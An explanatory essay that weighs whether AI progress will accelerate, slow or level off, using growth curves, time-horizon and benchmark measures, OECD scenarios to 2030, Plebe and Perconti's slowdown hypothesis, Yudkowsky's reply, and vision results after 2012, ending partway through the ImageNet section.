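# Will AI progress speed up, slow down or follow an S-curve? Plebe and Perconti's slowdown hypothesis and the evidence since

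## What it means for AI progress to speed up, slow down or level off

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s, and people who study it disagree about what will happen next. Some expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, which would speed up progress. Others expect each gain to be harder to achieve than the last, which would slow it down. A third possibility is an S-curve, in which fast progress levels off near a ceiling. The dispute began before there were good ways to measure AI, and it arises partly because people use "accelerate" to mean different things.

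The best-known case for AI progress speeding up comes from the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (reproduced in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth). Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was closer on the method, since he expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of the 2020s are artificial neural networks.

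A machine that could design a better machine would start an "explosion" only if the gains stayed large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, that successor designs one 5% more capable, and the gain keeps halving with each generation. Improvement continues forever, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. If every generation instead gains 10%, capability grows without limit. Good's reasoning is consistent with both cases, and most of the later argument is about which one AI research resembles.

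In the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues asked computer scientists, economists, philosophers and others to restate the idea as a claim that evidence could refute. The "singularity" is the radical break in human history that an intelligence explosion might cause. Most chapters carry a short critical reply, and the last part of the book is headed "Skepticism". Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti were among the sceptics. Their slowdown hypothesis holds that progress slows after each major success in AI or neuroscience, because the success reveals how complex the remaining problem is.

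In the overview chapter, Eden and colleagues set out a second route to the singularity, the "Argument from Acceleration". It extrapolates from the past: technology has long progressed at a rising pace, the pace should keep rising for some decades, and the result would transform human life. Unlike Good's argument, it relies on a historical trend rather than a self-improving machine, so either argument can fail without the other. Extrapolating requires a quantity to measure, and the editors' questions to their contributors included "What, if anything, can be said to be accelerating?" In essays of 1904 and 1909, the American writer Henry Adams measured technological progress by the coal that society consumed, wrote formulas for its acceleration and put the break at about 2025. Later writers preferred to use computations per second per dollar, or the total output of goods and services.

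### Three growth curves

Growth is exponential when a quantity y grows in proportion to its own size:

dy/dt = ky

Here dy/dt is the gain per unit of time and k is a constant. The percentage gain is the same every year, and the doubling time is constant at about 0.69/k. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the curve is a straight line.

Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate itself rises as the quantity rises:

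dy/dt = cy^(1+e), with e above 0

The constant c sets the pace, and e (an ordinary positive number here, not the base of natural logarithms) sets how strongly growth feeds back on itself. The percentage growth rate is now cy^e, so each doubling takes 1/2^e as long as the one before. With e equal to 1, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years and, on paper, y reaches infinity on a definite date.

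No physical quantity does that. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, treat sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. In finite systems, they write, friction typically pulls the growth rate down long before the infinite point, and the curve bends into an S. The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

dy/dt = ky(1 - y/K)

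K is the ceiling. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows toward zero. The inflection point is at K/2, where the absolute gain per year stops rising and starts to fall. The percentage gain falls from the start, though at first by too little to notice.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The logistic version has a ceiling of 100. In the hyperbolic version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

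| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 96 |
| 7 | 56 | 128 | about 2,750 |

In year 3 the logistic curve is only half a point below the exponential. In year 5 it is 25% lower, and in year 7, just past its inflection point, it is less than half as high. The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity in year 10.

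### What "accelerating" refers to

An exponential curve already accelerates in the everyday sense, because its steps get larger each year (1, then 2, then 4). On a logarithmic chart it is a straight line, which can look like steady progress even though the last doubling added more than all the earlier ones together. In the stricter sense, progress accelerates when its percentage growth rate rises, which bends the line on the logarithmic chart upward. An intelligence explosion requires the line to keep bending upward. A single bend is not enough, since progress may move to a steeper exponential, for instance because of a new training method, and then stay on it.

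Whether AI progress speeds up, slows down or levels off also depends on what is measured. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for hardware that does more per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms that need less computing power for the same result. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise. That growth is exponential, but how capability grows depends on its relationship to effective compute. If every equal step in capability takes ten times more effective compute, capability rises linearly, by one step a year. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between.

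Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, have a different problem, which is that scores cannot rise above 100%. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42% on a set of competition mathematics problems and its successor GPT-5 scored 99.6%. A later model can gain at most 0.4 percentage points, however much better it is at mathematics. An S-curve in a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of an S-curve in ability. In the usual statistical models of test-taking, the chance of success is a logistic function of ability, so even when ability rises at a steady rate, the chance of correctly answering a question of fixed difficulty follows an S-curve.

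Economic effects can lag behind all of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5. The model's technical gains were in line with scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and computing power, but OpenAI discontinued it. In medicine, AI systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years of approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely, whereas software developers took up coding assistants within one to four years of release. A forecast based only on hospitals would therefore look very different from one based only on programmers.

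### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Because AI models get close to the maximum score on individual benchmarks, researchers have looked for measures that have no maximum. One is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

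They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest took people a few seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of the longer ones, about eight hours of work, was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers turned every result into a pass or a fail. For each model they fitted

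p = σ(β(log h - log t))

where p is the chance of success on a task of human length t, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

A model with a one-hour horizon completes only about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% length. If the factor is five, this model completes 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the formula is symmetric, 20% of five-hour tasks. When the researchers plotted horizons against release dates from 2019 to early 2025, they got a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with horizons doubling about every seven months.

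Equal distances on that scale are not necessarily equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's later data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had assumed that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from the data. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI than shorter ones. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A series of models improving at a constant rate would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then appear to slow down, even though the underlying pace had not changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend. The method does not use release dates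 to fit the horizons, so it does not build that trend in.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks there were no valid human timings, so the measure uses an expert's estimate. The times also depend on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the AI results matched the contractors' times. The tasks are also tidy. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that software could score all of them automatically, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar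 rate, which gives some reassurance about the trend but less about the level.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Nguyen and Fithian class it with item-response theory, a family of methods from psychological testing. These methods use a record of who solved which items to jointly estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. The more a test-taker's ability exceeds an item's difficulty, the more likely they are to solve it. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on one scale if other models' results link their tests. When models score near the maximum on the old tests, harder ones can extend the scale.

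A time horizon is measured in familiar units such as hours, but an ECI score has no unit with meaning outside the index. The shape of an ECI chart is also easy to misread. In the common logistic version of item-response theory, adding a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of solving a given item by a fixed factor. A straight line on such an index corresponds to a straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the two charts that one measure of AI grows linearly and the other exponentially.

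Neither measure covers work whose success is hard to check. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of teaching a student and designing a building. They also expect faster progress on whatever is easy to measure, since developers can train directly on it, so both measures may rise faster than the abilities that no benchmark tests. The time horizon leaves out how long the AI itself takes to do a task, and neither measure accounts for the value of the result.

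### Four scenarios to 2030

The OECD's scenarios are a convenient summary of the range of outcomes in dispute. Bengio and colleagues adopted them for the *International AI Safety Report*, with a historical analogue for each. In an annex to the full paper, Hobbs and colleagues also give a rule for how the length of tasks that AI can complete would change in each scenario.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Rule for task length | Historical analogue |
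|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of much human support | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off at 500 knots after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" of the 1940s to 1960s |
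| Progress continues | Expert collaborators on digital tasks that take people a month | Doubling time stays constant | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | As good as humans or better at cognitive tasks | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The explanations behind the scenarios differ mainly in what happens to inputs such as computing power and data, and in how much improvement those inputs bring. In a stall, larger training runs stop producing worthwhile gains, investment drops sharply, or no major new algorithm arrives. In the slow case, the same pressures are milder, and current methods only partly overcome weaknesses such as difficulty learning on the job. Progress continues if computing power and data keep growing without serious obstacles before 2030. It accelerates if there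 are also significant algorithmic breakthroughs and AI coding assistants increasingly help build AI, which is a modest form of Good's loop.

Three of the rules match the ceiling, exponential and hyperbolic curves above, but "Progress slows" matches none of them. Under that rule, each doubling takes 1.3 times as long as the one before but adds twice as much task length, so the gain in minutes per month keeps rising and task length has no ceiling. Percentage growth would fall year after year while AI took on ever longer work, so people could keep disagreeing about whether progress was slowing, depending on which measure they used.

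Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios. They judged that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of them, and the experts they consulted agreed. The original stall scenario, in which progress stops soon after 2025, has since become harder to defend. Later in 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed an AI-driven port of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. Progress could still plateau, but it would have to do so at a higher level than the OECD drew.

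The scenarios also don't show how much the pace of progress differs between fields. In the data that Hobbs and colleagues used, the length of tasks that AI could complete half the time doubled about every seven months in software engineering, about every two and a half months for science questions and every 20 months for self-driving cars. They end all their projections at month-long tasks because they think the measure stops being a useful indicator beyond that.

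They call the 10% in the accelerating scenario "relatively arbitrary", and the projected timing depends heavily on it. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, their projection would reach the accelerating scenario's capability level in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration it would take until 2037.

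## Plebe and Perconti's slowdown hypothesis and Yudkowsky's reply

Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, of the University of Messina, based their argument on the history of brain research and of attempts to imitate the brain, since they had no time horizons or capability index to extrapolate. They thought this history was evidence against an intelligence explosion. *The slowdown hypothesis* (Plebe and Perconti, 2011) is an extended abstract of the argument, published on a blog. The full version is a chapter of the book that Eden and colleagues edited the following year.

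Plebe and Perconti accepted that human-like AI is possible. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer running a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had argued that human expertise depends on intuition that rules cannot capture. Plebe and Perconti found no objection of this kind compelling, and they thought that progress in neuroscience left the way to intelligent machines open. But they doubted that human-like systems would then quickly design something far more intelligent than themselves.

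Plebe and Perconti claim only that each major success so far has also been "a point of slowdown". In their overview, Eden and colleagues attribute to them the more radical view that the pace of change is slowing and "even starting to decline".

### Three successes and what followed

Their first case is vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in area V1 of the cat's brain, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each cell responds to a small patch of the visual field, and many respond most strongly to an edge or bar at a particular angle. In 1980 David Marr and Ellen Hildreth published a mathematical theory of how a visual system could find edges by blurring the image slightly, then marking the points where brightness changes most steeply. Plebe and Perconti write that researchers were confident this was a first step towards artificial vision as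 good as human vision. By their account, no similar discovery came in the next forty years. The success drew most research to V1, which turned out to do only a small part of visual processing, and the simplest part. They write that "almost nothing is known" of the areas beyond V1.

The second case is language. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in simple sentences. The network was recurrent, meaning that at each word it also received a copy of its internal state from the previous word, which gave it some memory of the sentence so far. Nobody had taught it grammar, but it came to treat words of the same type and similar meaning alike. Plebe and Perconti call it a breakthrough and also a "toy-model", with a vocabulary of just a few words. People expected fast progress to follow. In Plebe and Perconti's judgement, no other model had matched it twenty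 years later, and the minor improvements had required much more complex systems.

The third case is the oldest, and Plebe and Perconti call it the biggest success in the mathematical modelling of brain functions. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electric currents that flow across a nerve cell's membrane. The equations describe how the membrane lets sodium and potassium through at different voltages, and from this they reproduce the nerve impulse. Decades later, programmers built a powerful simulator around these equations. Plebe and Perconti write that, "oddly enough", no model of similar importance for the brain followed. In 2011 they said that there was no mathematical model of such basic processes as the passing of signals between cells, or the growth of the branches that receive those signals.

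In the chapter, Plebe and Perconti softened two of the three cases and left the passage on Elman unchanged. They no longer claimed that almost nothing was known beyond V1. They called vision the best-understood cognitive function in the brain and charted 13 lines of work modelling it, nine of them on areas beyond V1. They also cited models of signalling between cells and of the growth of nerve branches, and complained only that models of such processes were missing, limited or too simple.

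Of the three cases, only vision shows the whole pattern the hypothesis describes, in which a success reveals that the remaining problem is larger than people had thought. The other two show a success and then a long gap, which could have many causes, including slow computers. Plebe and Perconti also picked their cases by the size of the success, and the few decades after a field's biggest success will usually look disappointing even if the field advances at a steady pace.

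### From the cases to a forecast

The argument has roughly this form:

1. Several times, researchers have succeeded in explaining or simulating one component of human intelligence.
2. Each success revealed that the component was a small part of a much more complex function, and progress then slowed.
3. The idea of intelligence has itself grown more complex in the same way, as researchers have added abilities to it.
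4. Research on the way to human-like AI, and beyond it, will follow the same pattern.
5. So the arrival of human-like AI will not set off an intelligence explosion.

The first three premises are about the past, and the fourth is the forecast. Plebe and Perconti concede that they have "no knockdown argument" that the slowdown is intrinsic to building intelligent systems, only "good empirical evidence" so far. Their hypothesis is therefore an induction, which later evidence can weaken or overturn. Computer vision and language modelling both advanced rapidly after 2012. Others reached similar conclusions to Plebe and Perconti's at about the same time. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves wrote of a "complexity brake", and Theodore Modis argued from S-curves in the same book as Plebe and Perconti.

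The third premise rests on a point about how scientists simplify. Galileo ignored friction to study falling bodies with balls on an inclined plane. According to the chapter, early AI researchers ignored most of the mind to study intelligence as computation. While the definition of intelligence stayed narrow, results accumulated, and calculating machines soon surpassed people at arithmetic without help from machines that design machines. Since then, psychologists have proposed musical, spatial, emotional and social kinds of intelligence. Plebe and Perconti think knowledge now expands into new fields more than it builds on earlier results.

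A wider definition of intelligence can make AI look further from its goal even when the machines haven't changed. It does add to what a fully human-like system must be able to do. But an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities needed to design AI, and musical intelligence is probably not one of them.

### A list of problems that keeps growing

The chapter also contains a small mathematical model, which the abstract lacks. Suppose that intelligence consists of a set of processes, and that an artificial system's performance on process p is b, where 0 is "absolutely dull" and 1 is fully intelligent. The system's distance from full intelligence is the sum of the gaps:

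D = Σ(1 - b)

Research closes each gap over time, so D would shrink towards zero if the list of processes were fixed. In the model, though, a share of the processes "spawn" new ones after some years of research, because what looked like one process turns out to be two, or because the search for one process uncovers another. Plebe and Perconti simulated a hundred years, with new processes arriving every five years in one version and every eight in another, and D grew in both. When they then assumed that late discoveries mattered less and came less often, D hovered around 1 without falling.

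As a simplified example, suppose that the number of known processes doubles every decade, that each new one starts at zero performance, and that a decade of research halves every existing gap.

| Decade | Known processes | Total gap (D) | Total performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.7 | 5.3 |

The gap grows more than tenfold in forty years. Yet performance on every process improves throughout, and the total gain gets larger each decade, so progress accelerates even as the goal gets further away.

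Plebe and Perconti saw part of this. They point out that D measures the distance only to the processes known at the time, so it can be smaller at the start of research than a century later. They also give a version that includes every process intelligence requires and counts each undiscovered one as a gap of 1. In that version the total gap can only shrink, but they set it aside because nobody can know the full list in advance. Their charts therefore show growth in the amount of work that researchers know they have left. This is a reason to distrust early forecasts of human-like AI, but it is not evidence that the machines themselves improve more slowly.

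The growth of D also follows from the assumption about spawning. If the list grows by a fixed percentage, D eventually rises no matter how fast research closes each gap. Plebe and Perconti did not estimate that percentage from data, and they say they only wanted to show how a field could slow down.

The model assumes that every process improves at the same pace however many there are, which is too favorable to AI research. If a fixed number of researchers had to divide their time among ever more processes, each would advance more slowly, and the total gain per decade would stop rising. Plebe and Perconti add that new components have to work together with the old ones, and that understanding the connections is often harder than simulating the parts. Some discoveries instead speed up progress, and Plebe and Perconti give the example of neural networks, which helped many lines of research at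 once. Their model cannot show which effect is stronger, because that depends on how much work new ideas take.

### Deep Blue, Watson and machines that design machines

Good's argument requires a machine that is good at designing machines, whether or not it can do anything else. Plebe and Perconti anticipated this objection and replied that "not one" artificial system had shown this ability, even at an early stage. They wrote that the tools people called automatic programming merely helped human programmers write code at a higher level. They were describing AI in 2012, and their description no longer holds.

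They were also unimpressed by the most famous AI systems of the time. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and its Watson had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Plebe and Perconti wrongly describe Deep Blue as searching a database of 700,000 grandmaster games at 200 million positions a second. It reached those positions by looking ahead from the current one, and used the old games mainly as a guide to openings. But they were right that both machines were highly specialised. Watson's designers had sorted large numbers of *Jeopardy!* clues by the word that indicates what kind of answer to give. In a clue about a chess manoeuvre that speeds up the game, for example, that word is "maneuver", and the answer is castling. Watson then searched an enormous store of text for possible answers, and it could hardly have held an ordinary conversation.

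Plebe and Perconti also complained that neither machine worked like a brain. They argued that advances in neuroscience therefore could not improve such systems, and that the systems could not lead researchers to new components of intelligence. They had more hope for SyNAPSE, a $21 million project to build chips with a million artificial neurons and 10 billion connections per square centimetre. But they expected progress there to be slow too, because even the fastest chip is useless to someone who does not know what the brain's circuits compute.

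The slowdown hypothesis therefore depends on the assumption that people can build human-like AI only by working out the brain one process at a time, so that every unexpected difficulty in neuroscience delays AI. If engineers can build it another way, neuroscientists may keep finding complexity without delaying AI at all. Two of the three cases are mostly about understanding the brain, so they are good evidence that brains are hard to understand but much weaker evidence about how fast engineers can improve machines that work differently.

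### Consciousness and the social mind

Plebe and Perconti also write in the abstract that people who expect an intelligence explosion picture the mind as a set of skills inside one individual, which engineers can gradually strengthen until they exceed human skills. They call this picture "methodological solipsism" and think cognitive science has outgrown it. Externalist philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker's head, and researchers on embodied cognition hold that it depends on how the body acts in its surroundings. Much of human intelligence is also social, because people constantly interpret each other's behaviour as the result of beliefs and intentions.

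Plebe and Perconti also argue that a human-like machine would need a sort of social consciousness, because it must understand other minds. People predict what others will do by simulating them, which Plebe and Perconti think is the same kind of reasoning as silent inner speech. In their view, this reasoning needs an "inner space", which consciousness provides. But the study of consciousness keeps producing new and harder problems, such as why experience has a subjective quality at all, and they count this as another instance of the slowdown.

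In the chapter they left out the "inner space" but kept the claim that human intelligence, being social, requires some kind of consciousness. They added that a machine resembling people would have to take social context into account when reasoning about right and wrong. This raises old questions about what makes a moral judgement correct, which experiments cannot easily settle.

A reader objected in a comment under the abstract. If intelligence requires consciousness, then whoever builds an intelligent machine has thereby built a conscious one. If it does not, builders can ignore consciousness. Either way, the difficulty of consciousness cannot make intelligent machines harder to build. (The same reader doubted that Elman's network was as important as Plebe and Perconti thought, and took it for a way of learning which words tend to follow which, rather than syntax. The reader admitted to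 having only glanced at the paper.)

The second half of the objection is sound, but the first half is too quick. If intelligence requires consciousness, then any difficulty in producing consciousness was always part of the difficulty of producing intelligence. Recognizing this doesn't add to the task, but people who had overlooked it would have expected to finish too early, and that is the kind of mistake the slowdown hypothesis is about. The objection still has some force, because it is possible to produce something without understanding it. Evolution produced conscious animals without any theory of consciousness, and engineers might do the same. If so, philosophers' puzzles about subjective experience would not show how much work the engineers have left.

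The premise that intelligence requires consciousness also has little support. Plebe and Perconti appeal to how people predict each other and to what an ultraintelligent machine "intuitively speaking" should have. Neither shows that a system without experience could not make the same predictions. In another chapter of the book by Eden and colleagues, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon define intelligence as a system's capacity to efficiently reshape the world according to its preferences across many domains. They note that leading chess programs already pursue goals effectively without being conscious, though only in one narrow domain. A machine that designed better AI would be enough for Good's argument even if it weren't conscious.

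The argument about social intelligence is stronger if it doesn't rely on consciousness. Scientists depend on colleagues, instruments and earlier results, so a machine cleverer than any scientist would not necessarily do better than the whole scientific community. But an intelligence explosion does not have to come from a single machine, because large numbers of AI systems could work together too.

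### Yudkowsky's reply

The book includes a one-page reply to the chapter, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who has argued for years that an intelligence explosion is likely. He reads Plebe and Perconti as proposing a curve of diminishing returns, in which each further unit of intelligence takes more "optimization power". By that he means the work of finding better designs, whether by evolution or by an engineer.

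Yudkowsky first argues that the evolution of the human brain does not fit a curve of steeply diminishing returns. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, but only a few million to get from there to modern humans. If returns had diminished steeply, the last stage would have taken longest. He says that selection pressure was roughly constant while output rose. Brains became about four times larger, and he thinks it would be odd to describe the results as less than proportional.

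In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) next uses the first nuclear reactor to show how modest returns can compound. In a pile of uranium and graphite, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. When Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago on December 2, 1942, they drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, and the neutron level rose and settled again after each pull. Then they pulled the rod out another twelve inches. With k at 1.0006, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about 14 doublings.

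The third step is the feedback that begins when AI designs AI. People have improved their tools, farming and science, but they have not been able to use these advances to redesign their own brains. With AI, each round of design produces the designer for the next round. If a designer of constant ability has been getting steady or rising results, a designer that improves with every round should get results that rise faster. Yudkowsky writes that all the curves observed so far would have to turn sharply downward just past the human level to prevent an explosion. He adds that nobody has a realistic model that fits the history of human evolution and technology and avoids an explosion once the feedback starts.

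The reactor illustrates the logic, but it cannot show which case AI is in. Before the last pull, k was below 1, and the neutron level settled under the same physics. Even when k is above 1, the speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky says he does not intend to argue by analogy, and he treats the returns an AI would get from improving itself as an open problem.

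Yudkowsky's reply also fails to fully address Plebe and Perconti's claim, because they never drew a curve of returns. Their charts plot the gap to the known processes against time, with no variable for the amount of research. A field can produce fewer breakthroughs per decade because returns have fallen, funding has dried up, or researchers have moved on to harder goals. The chapter does not separate these causes, so evidence about returns cannot directly refute its claim about pace.

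In his reply, Yudkowsky divides models without an intelligence explosion into those that ignore the new feedback and those that ignore the historical record, and he puts Plebe and Perconti's in the second group. The first criticism fits their chapter better. They started from the historical record of three research fields, but their equations leave out any effect of better AI on the pace of research. They left it out because they saw no sign of machines that design algorithms, so the model cannot show that a slowdown would persist once such machines exist.

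### Evolution as evidence about research

Yudkowsky claims that evolution's output rose while its input stayed roughly constant. The first part of the claim holds up reasonably well if brain size counts as output. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, the earliest hominins (the human line after its split from the chimpanzees) had brains of about 350 millilitres. *Homo sapiens* reached an average of 1,499 millilitres in the late Stone Age, roughly seven million years later. Researchers disagree about the path between these points. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* reports a gradual increase relative to body size, which was slower in early species and faster in later ones such as *Homo heidelbergensis*. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds little change from 3.2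 to 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change until 0.7 million, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. Neither pattern looks like steadily diminishing returns.

The second half is weaker. The different trends within species are evidence against a single, constant pressure towards larger brains, and the steeper trend in later species suggests that selection became stronger. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that selection had almost certainly come to focus more on brains, since better thinking is more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions. If selection pressure, the input, rose along with the output, the record does not show that returns increased. They could have been constant or even fallen somewhat.

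Yudkowsky then defended a narrower claim, that returns cannot have diminished sharply. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N individuals, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had become tiny, nearly all of them would have died out and the brain would have stopped evolving. This is a good argument about fitness but is less conclusive about intelligence, because a slightly cleverer individual may gain a large advantage, for example if everyone competes for the cleverest mate. Yudkowsky allows for this but does not think it changes the overall conclusion.

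Brain size is also a poor guide to what humans can do. There are many more humans than chimpanzees, and they pass on what they learn, so better brains alone do not account for the Moon landings. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for a long time, and progress would have been fast once selection began to reward them. On this view, humans rose rapidly because evolution began selecting for different things, so their rise is little evidence about the returns to effort that aims at intelligence from the start.

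Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI capability. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a response to Pope, is more cautious about what can be learned from human evolution. Human genes evolved for about ten thousand generations in conditions that culture had shaped, so a trait that is unusual in modern humans did not necessarily cause the rise in human capability.

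Even a complete record of brain evolution would not measure the returns to research. Natural selection cannot plan, and it keeps a change only if it is immediately useful, which is why animals almost never evolved wheels. Engineers can imagine a complete design and fix its problems before they build anything. Yudkowsky concludes that improving intelligence should be easier for engineers than for evolution at every stage. But he admits that progress could follow a differently shaped curve for each. Engineers might take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, even though evolution took far less time over the second step than the first. He would be "astonished" by this, but he cannot rule it out. Plebe and Perconti's cases are also largely about how long understanding takes, and evolution improved brains without having to understand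 them.

### Human researchers and machine researchers

Plebe and Perconti's induction has a similar gap. All the researchers in their three cases were human, and those of 2011 were no more intelligent than those of 1952. At most, the cases show that the problems got harder. Progress need not slow if the researchers improve or multiply faster than the problems get harder. We can learn little from histories of human research about researchers that can copy themselves, share what they learn directly and run on faster hardware. Such researchers might take a few months to solve a problem that occupies people for twenty years, or they might take almost as long as people do if most of the time goes on slow experiments.

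Yudkowsky's demand for a sudden downturn just past the human level is also too strong, because it follows only if the rising curves of human evolution apply to AI research. If they do not, the gains from each round of redesign could shrink from the beginning, and improvement could level off with no special turning point. Yudkowsky described such a future in 2013 and called it the "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, finding better designs becomes exponentially harder, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets a return of only log(w), and reinvesting that return adds very little. He thinks history is evidence against this, but mostly for the evolutionary reasons above.

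The absence of a good model doesn't favour his side either. In the same report he quotes a 2010 survey of formal models of technological speed-ups, in which Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, still judged the growth assumptions behind the idea "undersupported".

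## Vision, language and neuron models since 2012

Plebe and Perconti took their evidence from vision, language and neuron models. Progress sped up in vision the year their chapter came out and in language a few years later. Only neuron modelling has developed roughly as they expected.

### Object recognition and the rest of vision

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. There were 1,000 categories, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The Toronto team's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Plebe (2023), in *Inquietudini e misteri della mente artificiale*, gives 16.4%, the team's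 result without extra training photographs from outside the competition.

The network had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. The first five layers were convolutional, which means each slid small filters across the whole image, so a filter could detect its pattern anywhere. Each layer worked on the output of the one before, which let later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The researchers trained the filters on 1.2 million labelled photographs instead of designing them by hand. They used backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and then adjusts it slightly. After training, many first-layer filters responded to edges at a particular angle, much like the V1 cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described in 1959.

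If success were a point of slowdown, the yearly improvements should have become smaller after 2012. These are the lowest errors of each year, without outside photographs:

| Year | Lowest top-5 error | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

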